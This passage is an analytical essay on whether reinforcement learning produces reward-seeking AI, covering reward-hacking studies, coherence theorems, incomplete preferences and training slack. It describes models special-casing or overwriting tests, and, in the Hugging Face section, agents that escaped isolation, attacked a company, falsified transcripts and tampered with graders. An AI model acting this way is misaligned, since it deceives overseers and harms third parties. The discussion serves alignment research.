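The critic is right about play, since more search does correct a bias toward capturing pieces. But in Go the reward depends only on who won. AlphaZero has no move that would raise its score without winning, so it never faces the choice in Turner's definition. It shows that a planner can aim very accurately at what a reward measures, but not that a planner aims at the reward itself.

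Restricting the argument to policy gradients doesn't fully protect it either, because a simple learning rule can produce a network that does its own learning. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a network with no memory, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. Once its weights are fixed, it keeps pulling that lever even if the reward moves to the right one. But if the network has a memory, receives its own past rewards as input, and is trained while the reward moves repeatedly between the levers, it will still switch levers after a few failures once its weights are fixed.

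Such a network behaves as though it were estimating the chance that the levers have been swapped. If the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 99, each failure multiplies those odds by 4. After four failures in a row the odds are 256 to 99, so switching levers is more likely to bring a reward.

So policy gradients can produce more than fixed habits. It is less clear whether this network is a reward optimizer, since pulling the lever that pays is its entire task. It can also follow reward only because it reads its rewards as input. In the basic setup for language models, the reward arrives after the answer and changes the weights, and the model never sees it. (A coding agent that can run its own tests sees something close.)

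### Exploration and selection

Textbook theorems guarantee that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner argues that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world. If some drug on the other side of the world were enormously rewarding, an agent that met the conditions would eventually travel there and take it. But a real agent that tried every action would soon kill itself, so practical systems don't explore that thoroughly.

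An agent might still press the reward button by accident early in training, and credit assignment would then make it more likely to press the button again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

That advice is hard to apply to a language model, which may already be able to exploit its grader when reinforcement begins. *SimHack* (2026) measures how often a model cheats on programming problems before any reinforcement, with the aim of predicting when hacking will appear. The training reward is

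r = 0.5 × [the code compiles] + 3 × [it passes the real tests or the loophole check]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. A correct solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5. In one environment, the prompt mentions a function that will test the solution but doesn't show it, and the model can cheat by overwriting that function. In the other, the model can cheat by memorizing the examples in the prompt.

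The researchers draw 1,024 samples per problem in the first environment and 256 in the second. A hack with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each attempt has about a 64 per cent chance of turning up at least once in 1,024 attempts, and about a 23 per cent chance in 256. Once found, it is strengthened by the learning rule as much as an honest solution of the same probability would be. Turner is right that learners don't try everything, but a model that samples this much can find a rare hack anyway. The hack is a way past one check, though, and the model can find it without reasoning about reward.

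Another objection is that researchers adopt training methods that earn high reward across many tasks and drop the ones that don't, so the field as a whole may be searching for a way to build reward maximizers. The critic who raised this guessed that an agent trained with Dreamer, a powerful general-purpose method, to find cheese in a maze would look more like a maximizer than one trained with a method that was merely good enough.

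Turner's general reply to arguments from selection is that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people don't try to have as many children as they can. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded goal is the only red object around, agents that head for red objects do as well as agents that want reward. So selection alone doesn't prove that trained systems will aim at reward, but this reply is somewhat weaker when training is broad enough that few other things accompany reward in every situation.

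### Learners that already know about reward

Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument. It assumed that agents know nothing about reward when reinforcement starts, but language models read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, during pretraining. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood this in 2022, and that reinforcement could well strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has.

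He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he used to, for two further reasons. First, models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward, and may act it out once they classify themselves as clever AIs. Second, he thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he has said what published result would prove him wrong. After ordinary training, and without being told to maximize reward, a system would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

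### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

By 2025, language models were cheating on tests often enough that people asked Turner whether reward was their target after all. He answered that "reward hacking" had referred to two behaviours since researchers defined it in 2016. One is trying to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. The other, specification gaming, is finding an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing a test's expected outputs into the program. He judged that what people had observed was basically all specification gaming, which his 2022 argument did not address.

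*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a typical test for hacks. It counts a response as a hack if it earns the reward while a loophole is open and fails once the loophole is closed. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to copy an answer hinted at in the prompt, and failed when the experimenters removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one. This shows that the answer depended on the loophole, but not why the model used it, since a model could copy a hint without thinking about the reward.

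Reading a model's reasoning also doesn't settle whether it aims at reward itself. Turner points out that when a model writes that some step will earn higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a way of talking about AI that it learned in pretraining, or seeking reward as a means to something else. It may also want reward for its own sake, and only this last possibility contradicts his argument.

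To tell the motives apart, one needs situations in which they lead to different actions:

| Situation | Cares about the task | Habit of satisfying checks | Seeks reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct solution passes the check | Solves the task | Solves the task | Solves the task |
| The check is wrong, and only a special-cased answer passes | Solves the task and fails the check | Special-cases | Special-cases |
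| The check is wrong, and the model knows it no longer affects reward | Solves the task | Special-cases | Has no reason to special-case |
| The model can edit its stored score directly | Leaves the score alone | Probably leaves the score alone | Raises the score |

When passing a check determines the reward, a model that habitually satisfies checks behaves just like one that seeks reward. Turner's evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gradually nudged a version of Claude towards editing the reward function itself. By Turner's count, the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong general drive for reward in that model, but only weak evidence about later models, which have been through much more reinforcement learning.

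### The right act for the wrong reason

If reinforcement strengthens whatever led to a rewarded act, a model might learn to hack even if no hack was ever rewarded. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested this on programming problems that each included one wrong test case. To pass every test, a program had to treat that case specially.

The experimenters told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to make sure it passed the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It special-cased the solution in 28 per cent of its answers. The experimenters drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks using a second model as judge and a check by hand, which left 146 honest answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers in two ways, once with the original instruction in the prompt and once without the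 encouragement to hack.

The model hacked less on new problems of the same kind when training kept the instruction in the prompt, but significantly more than before training when the instruction was removed, even though every answer it had learned from was honest. The experimenters report that it then hacked nearly as much as after ordinary training on only hacks. A commenter objected to that comparison because ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt, which partly taught the model to hack when told to.

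The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. In half of these passages it mentions the test cases, in 32 per cent it says it intends to pass them, and in 20 per cent it notes that one is wrong. In one problem, the model has to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. It notices that a test gives 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0, and considers adding a special case to pass that test, but then writes the function without one. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce all of this text, including the part about getting round the test.

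The probability of a response splits into two factors. If x is the prompt, t the reasoning and y the answer, then

log π(t, y | x) = log π(t | x) + log π(y | t, x)

and training raises both terms on the right. Some invented figures illustrate how this can increase hacking. Suppose the model initially reasons about tests in 10 per cent of its answers, and hacks in 40 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest, for a total of 5.8 per cent. Training on honest answers lowers the two hacking rates to 30 and 1 per cent, but it also makes the model reason about tests half the time. The total rises to 15.5 per cent.

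If the model had reasoned about tests 90 per cent of the time all along, the same drop in the two rates would have cut its hacking from 36 to 27 per cent. This fits the results Azarbal and colleagues got when they trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before the training. In every model, leaving out the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

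Turner, who had suggested that perfect labels might not be enough, took the result as a success for the view that reward strengthens the computations that preceded it. One commenter replied that this conflates two claims. Training on a passage of reasoning clearly makes that passage more likely, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen the internal computation that first produced it, because the update favours whatever change to the weights most easily makes those words more likely. The experiment is mainly evidence about written reasoning, while Turner's original argument was about internal computation.

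Another commenter on *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* noted that removing the hacks makes the training data differ from the test conditions, so the result departs less from earlier work than it seems to. The experimenters also agreed that training on the answers alone, without the reasoning, would be very informative. They found the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not the cause of hacking in today's frontier models.

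Even on the narrower reading, a model's reasons for a rewarded act can matter as well as the act. If a model reaches an honest answer by thinking about the grader, reward strengthens that thinking along with the honesty, and grading the answers perfectly wouldn't prevent this.

Some researchers use the same effect in reverse. In inoculation prompting, trainers add a statement justifying the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt, so that the model associates the behaviour with the statement and is less likely to produce it when the statement is absent. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the triggers for harmful behaviour outside the normal range of prompts.

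*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to get similar protection by changing what the model believes. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being aligned. They then trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, where it could earn reward by tricks such as exiting before any test ran. Despite the documents, the hacking still led to misbehaviour in other areas. This suggests that the context in which a model earns its reward may matter more than what it has read about hacking, as one would expect from shard theory, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

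### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The hardest case for Turner comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. This benchmark requires an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, which evaluates AI models, examined what followed. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to leave each other messages, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

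Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents worked out how the benchmark generated its flags. But they believed, from reading the ExploitGym paper, that a scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. (OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags.) They therefore worked on replacing the target programs with easier ones, falsifying their transcripts and tampering with the grading. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

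Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 participants who joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. The main motive seemed to be the scorer for around 60 per cent and solutions for roughly 30 per cent. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

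Tampering with a grader is closer to reward-seeking than the hacking Turner discussed in 2025. It goes beyond finding an unintended solution, so "basically all specification gaming" no longer describes what people have observed. But an agent given an impossible task can't choose between completing the task and getting the reward, so its behaviour doesn't show which it would prefer. The tampering also happened in evaluations, where the scores presumably would not have changed any weights. If so, the agents were pursuing a score and not reward in the strict sense.

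A learned habit of studying graders would explain some of the details better. Agents often joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping to find something interesting. They also worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could have read. Wijk and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught them not to worry about this, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning. The agents might equally have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper, and a reward-seeker with the same belief would have behaved the same way.

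Other behaviour fits neither explanation well. Some agents set up scripts to report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their work and shut down. This risked their own task and could help only the others. Some volunteered to crash their own target program as an experiment, even though they would almost certainly fail if the experiment didn't work. Many of these volunteers believed they were already disqualified and so had little to lose. But the investigators also found agents sharing discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

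The most likely explanation is a mixture of a wish to pass, a strong interest in how scorers work, and an inclination to help other agents. Shard theory easily accommodates such a mixture but didn't predict this one, so the result gives it only modest support. A better test would be to tell similar agents that nobody will score their work and see whether they keep investigating the scorer. It would also help to know which thoughts had led to reward in training, but METR's investigation didn't cover that.

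The agents responded differently. According to the version posted on LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another had promised to crash its target program, then tried to put it off for two hours. When a fellow agent pressed it to keep its word, it reasoned that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness and the value to the others were reasons to go ahead. It apparently decided to crash the program.

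## When does a set of values count as inconsistent?

An agent that spends two hours putting off keeping a promise is in conflict, but its values may still be consistent. They could form one stable ranking in which fairness and the unspent budget rank almost equally. People call values inconsistent for several reasons, some of which do the agent no harm.

### Four patterns of choice

Someone who wants coffee at breakfast and tea at night values different things in different contexts. We can test for this by offering her both drinks several times in each context and seeing whether her usual choice changes with the context. We can also test whether her values in the two contexts conflict, by letting her pay at breakfast to fix what she will drink at night. She would decline, because at breakfast she is happy to have tea later. The dieter who hides her Oreos would pay to fix what she eats later,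 because she ranks the same outcome differently in her two contexts.

An agent has cyclic preferences if it prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. No set of numbers can represent this ranking, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. The test is to offer all three pairs while keeping the context fixed. This is hard with an agent made of shards, because an option, such as an Oreo on the table, can also trigger a shard. It helps to keep all three options in view and vary only which two the agent may take.

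Random variation between repeated choices can look like a cycle. Suppose an agent ranks A above B above C, but picks the lower-ranked option in 20 per cent of its choices. If we offer each pair once, the answers will form a cycle 16 per cent of the time. Offering each pair many times and taking the majority choice makes this error less likely. Trained networks often need this repeated testing because they usually sample their actions. The same values can therefore produce different actions, as with the baby that reaches for the juice with probability 0.82 but sometimes looks away.

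Preferences are incomplete when an agent neither prefers one of two options nor regards them as equally good. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley gave the example of someone who has no preference between a career as an accountant and a career as a musician. She may still have none if the accountant's salary goes up by a dollar, whereas if she had been indifferent, the extra dollar would have made her prefer accounting. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and the test for it is to improve one option slightly and see whether the agent now reliably chooses it.

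A noisy chooser is harder to tell from one with a gap. Suppose the noisy chooser picks between two options with the same formula as the baby, 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the difference in value. If the options are equal and we improve one by 0.1, the chance of choosing it rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent. An experimenter would need about 1,600 trials for that rise to reach two standard errors. If the chooser has a gap instead, the frequency doesn't change until the improvement is large enough to make it prefer the improved option.

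### A money pump, and a way out of it

Suppose an agent owns a painting, A, and a dealer owns two others, B and C. The agent pays 1 dollar to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. It now has the painting it started with and 3 dollars less. If they repeat these trades every day for a month, the dealer makes about 90 dollars. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

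If an outcome consists of a painting and an amount of money, no utility function fits these choices. The agent would have to value B at least a dollar more than A, C at least a dollar more than B, and A at least a dollar more than C, so A would have to be worth at least 3 dollars more than itself.

But we can also describe an outcome as having a certain painting on the wall at a certain time of day. Suppose the agent values these outcomes, in dollars, as follows:

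| Time of day | A on the wall | B on the wall | C on the wall | Swap the agent pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0 | 2 | 0 | A for B |
| Midday | 0 | 0 | 2 | B for C |
| Evening | 2 | 0 | 0 | C for A |

Each swap now costs 1 dollar and brings a benefit worth 2. Over the day the agent gains 6 and pays 3, for a net gain of 3. Keeping A on the wall all day would have given it only 2. The agent would make all three swaps even if it planned the whole day in advance.

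Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on a reference site about mathematics and AI, gives a similar example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. If you prefer San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, you will waste a lot of money on taxis. But someone who works in San Francisco, dines in Oakland and sleeps in San Jose makes the same trips without wasting money.

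Turner has pointed out that utility theory requires consistent choices among gambles over outcomes but doesn't specify what an outcome is. It could be a state of the world or an entire history of the universe. So calling someone's shards "inconsistent" has no definite meaning until we say what the outcomes are. The painting buyer is inconsistent if the outcomes leave out the context, but a utility maximizer if they include it.

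The second description fits easily because it has nine adjustable numbers and only three choices to account for. As with Pope's brick, such a fit is uninformative unless the description uses few contexts and predicts choices that nobody has yet observed. "Likes A in the evening" passes this test if the agent keeps buying A every evening.

Whether values count as inconsistent also depends on whether the agent would object to its own choices in other contexts. Someone who really enjoys having three paintings a day won't pay to stop the trades. But if the owner begged the dealer each morning not to call again, as the dieter hides her biscuits, adding the time of day to the outcomes would produce a utility function without removing the conflict.

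The rule for combining bids affects which of these patterns a shard agent can show. If the active shards' bids add up, each option gets a total, and these totals give the agent a complete and transitive ranking as long as the same shards are active and bid in the same way. Its choices can form a cycle only if the context changes from one choice to the next, and the options on offer may themselves change the context.

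Another way to make the question meaningful is to specify in advance what counts as an outcome. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, also by Wentworth and Lorell, considers an agent that moves through a series of states and values only the final one. In the paintings example, the 3 dollars are then a plain loss, because the agent could have ended the day with A and kept its money. The theorem covers only cases without uncertainty, and its proof fails if the agent is unsure what state it is in.

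A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* complained that people go from saying that an agent's behaviour fits a utility function to saying that the agent looks like a maximizer on the inside, or that it maximizes something we should fear, though either conclusion needs a separate argument.

### What the expected-utility theorem proves

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard theorem connecting preferences with utility. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and it has four axioms:

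- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. This rules out preferential gaps.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. This rules out cycles.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third thing into two lotteries doesn't reverse a preference between them. Someone who prefers coffee to tea also prefers a coin flip between coffee and juice to a coin flip between tea and juice.
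- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y exactly when

Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(yᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that X gives to outcome xᵢ, and qᵢ is the probability that Y gives to outcome yᵢ. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as with a temperature scale. If we give a working day the utility 0 and a holiday the utility 1, and someone finds an ordinary day off exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of a holiday and a 70 per cent chance of work, then the day off has utility 0.3.

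The theorem isn't about losing money. To conclude that capable agents will maximize expected utility, writers on AI risk add a claim about dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Arbital describes coherence theorems as showing, roughly, that an agent must be following dominated strategies if its behaviour doesn't fit a consistent global ranking. A very capable agent would presumably avoid dominated strategies, so its behaviour would fit such a ranking.

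### Thornley's objection

In 2023 Thornley argued that no theorem proves this. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor a similar one by the statistician Leonard Savage mentions dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" results show that certain agents will accept bets that are sure to lose, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

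Money-pump arguments link preferences to losses, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses. Suppose someone has the accountant's job, A. She has no preference between A and the musician's job, B, or between B and A−, which is the accountant's job with a dollar less pay. She could swap A for B and then B for A−, and end up a dollar worse off. However, her preferences don't require her to make the second swap. She can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down.

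Thornley shows that this rule never makes her act against her preferences if she knows which trades are coming, can predict her own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule could make her act against her preferences only if it forbade B for being worse than A, leaving her with C when she preferred B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. She would have seen this in advance and kept A.

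An agent with cyclic preferences can also escape a money pump by making a plan and sticking to it, but at some point it has to refuse a swap it wants. Thornley credits this observation to Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher whose 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms. His arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so Thornley's objection weakens those too.

Some critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the term for any proof that an agent must be consistent in a particular way to avoid a specified kind of harm to itself, and there are plenty of those. But this reply doesn't establish that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximize expected utility. A more substantial reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences may never suffer a sure loss but still miss sure gains.

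### Committees with vetoes

In 2019 Wentworth illustrated incomplete preferences with a pizza buyer who won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, but will trade either for a pizza with both. He compared this buyer to a committee where one member wants pepperoni, another wants mushrooms, and each can veto any trade. The committee makes a trade only if at least one member gains and none loses. The members' total utility therefore rises with every trade, so no series of trades can leave the committee with its original pizza and less money.

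Wentworth showed that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, provided they contain no cycles. The committee prefers one option to another exactly when all its members do, and the more complicated the pattern of gaps in the preferences, the more members it needs. He also thought this described financial markets. Traders exchange goods only when both sides benefit, so nobody can exploit the market as a whole. Yet the market has no single utility function, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders.

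Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, later changed Wentworth's mind, in a conversation that Soares reconstructed as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Soares pointed out that the members of a committee can sign contracts. *Why Not Subagents?* works this out with two people who have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
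|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But when a dealer offers them trades, John vetoes swapping their mushroom pizza for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping an anchovy pizza for pepperoni. They could agree in advance to give up their vetoes.

Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With the vetoes, they always keep what they have, which gives David 2 on average and John 1.5. If they give up the vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

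If the offers are less evenly balanced, this contract may be bad for one of them. Suppose they start with mushroom only 20 per cent of the time. David's average would then fall from 2.6 to 2.2, because he would lose anchovy far more often than he gained it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability ¼, they get anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. David's average rises to 2.8, and John's from 1.2 to 1.4.

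The general argument applies whenever the committee prefers B to A and can't rank a third option, C, against either. It can then gain by ranking C above A, or B above C, with suitable probabilities. Once no such case remains, a utility function fits the committee's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such committees are unstable, because their members have an incentive to become a single utility maximizer.

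They present this as a sketch that they hope someone will make rigorous, and list several weaknesses. The members must agree on how likely each offer is, and negotiations could break down. The members also consider the future when they sign the contract but not when they trade, although this could be realistic if a designer or training process sets the agent's preferences beforehand.

### Must an agent fill its gaps?

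Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the gain comes from the members' short-sightedness. If an agent with the same gaps has mushroom and foresees that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it can make the first swap and then either keep the anchovy or take the pepperoni. Either way, it won't be left with mushroom. He calls this way of choosing the Caprice Rule. An agent that doesn't foresee the second offer may keep its mushroom, but it won't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

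Wentworth answered that even agents that can look ahead rarely know which trades they will get. Thornley then extended his rule to cover uncertain offers. If there is a 50 per cent chance of pepperoni being offered later, the agent can treat taking the anchovy as a lottery, compare it with mushroom, and avoid whichever it likes less. If it has no preference between them, it may keep the mushroom. One commenter objected that keeping the mushroom is a dominated strategy. Taking the anchovy, and then the pepperoni if possible, would give the agent something better half the time and something it can't rank against mushroom the other half, so it would never do worse.

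The disagreement is about whether "no preference" counts as "at least as good". If it did, strange results would follow. Let A+ be the accountant's job with an extra dollar, and suppose the agent can't rank B against either A or A+. A fair three-way draw decides what each of these lotteries pays:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | A+ | B | A |
| Lottery Y | A | A+ | B |
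| Lottery Z | B | A | A+ |

X gives a better outcome than Y on the first draw, and the agent can't rank their outcomes on the other draws. By the commenter's standard, the agent should prefer X to Y, and by the same reasoning Y to Z and Z to X. These preferences form a cycle, even though the three lotteries give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Thornley makes the general point that this standard can produce cyclic preferences, which is a good reason not to impose it on agents with gaps in their preferences.

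*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, by a participant in a 2023 research training programme, supports his view with theorems that hold for decision trees of any size. It rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that preferential gaps make agents follow dominated strategies.

Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might benefit from filling the gaps of a short-sighted agent, but says that this depends on which trades are likely. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Half the time, choosing B would have led on to A+, and half the time, choosing A would have led on to an improved version of B. The chance that it misses an improvement is

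0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5

whatever *p* is, so giving it a fixed preference wouldn't help. If one kind of opportunity is more common than the other, it would.

Thornley also concedes that an agent under no pressure to fill its gaps may still have no reason to keep them. An agent usually resists changes to its preferences because they would lead it to choose things it now likes less. But if it has a gap between A and B and acquires a preference for A, it will choose A, which is no worse than B by its present values. Thornley calls this a serious limitation of his own plan, set out in *The Shutdown Problem*, to train agents with incomplete preferences. The plan relies on gaps to make agents let people switch them off, since an agent with no preference between two outcomes can refuse to give anything up to make one of them more likely.

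### Strong and weak coherence

Shard theorists can accept most of this without accepting that advanced agents will have one fixed goal. Critics of coherence arguments call an agent strongly coherent if it maximizes the same utility function over states of the world in every context and throughout its existence. A weakly coherent agent avoids trades that leave it worse off by its own values, but those values can depend on context and change with experience.

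One argument against strong coherence is that agents have simpler ways to avoid losses. The owner of the paintings could remember what it had paid for that day and refuse to buy back a painting it had already given up. It would lose 2 dollars in the first round but never complete a circle. In response to a similar suggestion, Wentworth said that such an agent has no real cycle. Its memory is part of its state, so it never returns to an earlier state, and a committee can represent its preferences.

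The money-pump argument also needs a fixed standard for measuring the loss. A woman who sells her piano at age 20 and buys another at 40 has less money than if she had kept the first, but if she had no interest in music during those years, it is hard to call either decision a mistake. Turner thinks of utility as something like a yardstick for trade-offs in a particular context, such as how many chances to make diamonds an ice cream is worth, and not as a target for the agent's search.

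But when one context leads to another, weak coherence is more demanding than it may seem. Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* starts with a program that calculates the Fibonacci numbers: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. If the program stores its results, we can check them for coherence by seeing whether each is the sum of the two before it.

The same kind of check works for an agent with stored values. Suppose the agent has learned to value being in the hall at 10, but the only thing worth doing there is going on to the kitchen, which it values at 6 and must give up 1 to reach. By its own figures the hall is worth 5, yet it would give up as much as 10 to get in. A shard that formed in one context and never adjusted to what happens in the next could make an agent give up too much in this way. Now suppose each state's stored value agrees with those of the states it leads to. If there is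 no uncertainty and only the final state matters, an agent following those values acts as if it were maximizing one fixed ranking of final states. Values needn't agree in this way across contexts that don't affect each other, such as choosing a drink at breakfast and choosing one at night.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a moderate version of the coherence argument against fellow AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had denied that coherence makes advanced AI goal-directed. Grace argues that coherence arguments describe a force that acts on agents, a weaker claim than that every agent must end up maximizing utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of coherence arguments, expects that if optimization is strong and general enough, it will remove any inconsistency that is wasteful and easy to detect, so that people could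 no longer predict one in advance.

Thornley's objection shows that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without following dominated strategies, but an agent may still overpay for the hall every day until something corrects it. Whether training corrects it depends on how much overpaying reduces the agent's reward, if at all.

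## How do optimization strength and slack affect coherence?

An agent that overpays to get into the hall loses a little reward every day. Some training processes would correct this, while others would let it pass. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this leeway slack in *On "slack" in training*, and illustrates it with two firms. One, a financial firm, immediately fires anyone who falls behind in making profits, so the people who remain probably think about little besides profits, or whatever their supervisors take for profits. At the other, employees drink martinis at lunch, pursue projects only vaguely related to the business, and need to bring in some profit only now and then.

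We can infer a lot about an employee's goals from his survival at a strict firm, but very little from his survival at a relaxed one. Training works similarly. If a certain kind of model would earn less reward than its abilities allow, that is a strong reason to expect a different kind of model when training has little slack, but hardly a reason when it has a lot. Carlsmith warns that he can't make the distinction much more precise, and that thinking in these terms may be misleading.

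### Slack, optimization strength and variety

Low reward does not always mean there is slack. A chess network that loses because it can't see far enough ahead may be getting as much reward as it can.

Slack also differs from optimization strength, which is how far training pushes a policy towards the highest available reward through search, exploration and the number of updates. Stronger optimization usually leaves less slack, but not always. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that standard training of language models on checkable problems stalls after a few hundred steps, because the accumulated penalty for drifting from the starting model comes to dominate. Further updates then achieve little, even though the model could earn more reward.

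Carlsmith uses another example to separate slack from the variety of training situations. A trainer rewards a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold things in its training environments. A model that wants gold things in general does just as well there as one that wants gold coins, however strong the optimization for reward is. More slack leaves room for models that collect fewer coins, perhaps because they sometimes chase red things or think for too long before setting off. To separate wanting coins from wanting gold things in general, the trainer has to change the situations, for instance by making a gold cupcake easier to reach than a coin and rewarding only the coin.

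Low slack would remove the inconsistency in a model that chases red things in some contexts and coins in others. It would not correct a model that consistently pursues anything gold, even though that is the wrong goal.

### Which policies survive

A simple way to formalize slack is to say that training can end with any policy whose expected reward is within ε of the maximum:

{ π : J(π) ≥ J_max − ε }

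where J(π) is the average reward that policy π earns in training, and J_max is the highest average that any available policy earns. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use this set to study goal misgeneralization. They consider training environments where some fraction α of the situations tell the intended goal apart from a proxy, and the rest reward both equally. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in most situations and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no greater than ε, the policy is in the set.

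One of their environments closely resembles the problem of the overpriced hall. A mouse in a maze collects keys, which are useful only for opening chests. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake does about as well as any other. The test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, and the same mouse wastes time gathering keys it can't use. As Lang suggested could happen, the mouse has come to treat a means to reward as an end.

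Suppose, using invented figures, that this habit loses the mouse 0.5 in mazes with surplus keys, and that 2 per cent of the training mazes have them. The average loss is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the habit persists if ε is 0.02. The trainer can remove it by reducing ε below 0.01 or by raising the proportion of such mazes above 4 per cent. In this calculation, variety and low slack can substitute for each other, as long as the proportion isn't zero.

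Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the proportion of mazes that distinguished the goals, from 0.001 to 10 per cent. With ordinary training, mice kept overvaluing keys until the proportion reached about 10 per cent. The threshold was similar in an environment where the proxy for finding cheese was going to the top left corner, and about 1 per cent where the cheese usually lay on a dish. In the dish environment, much longer training made the mice slightly more robust. These thresholds fit the theory, but the experimenters didn't measure or control ε.

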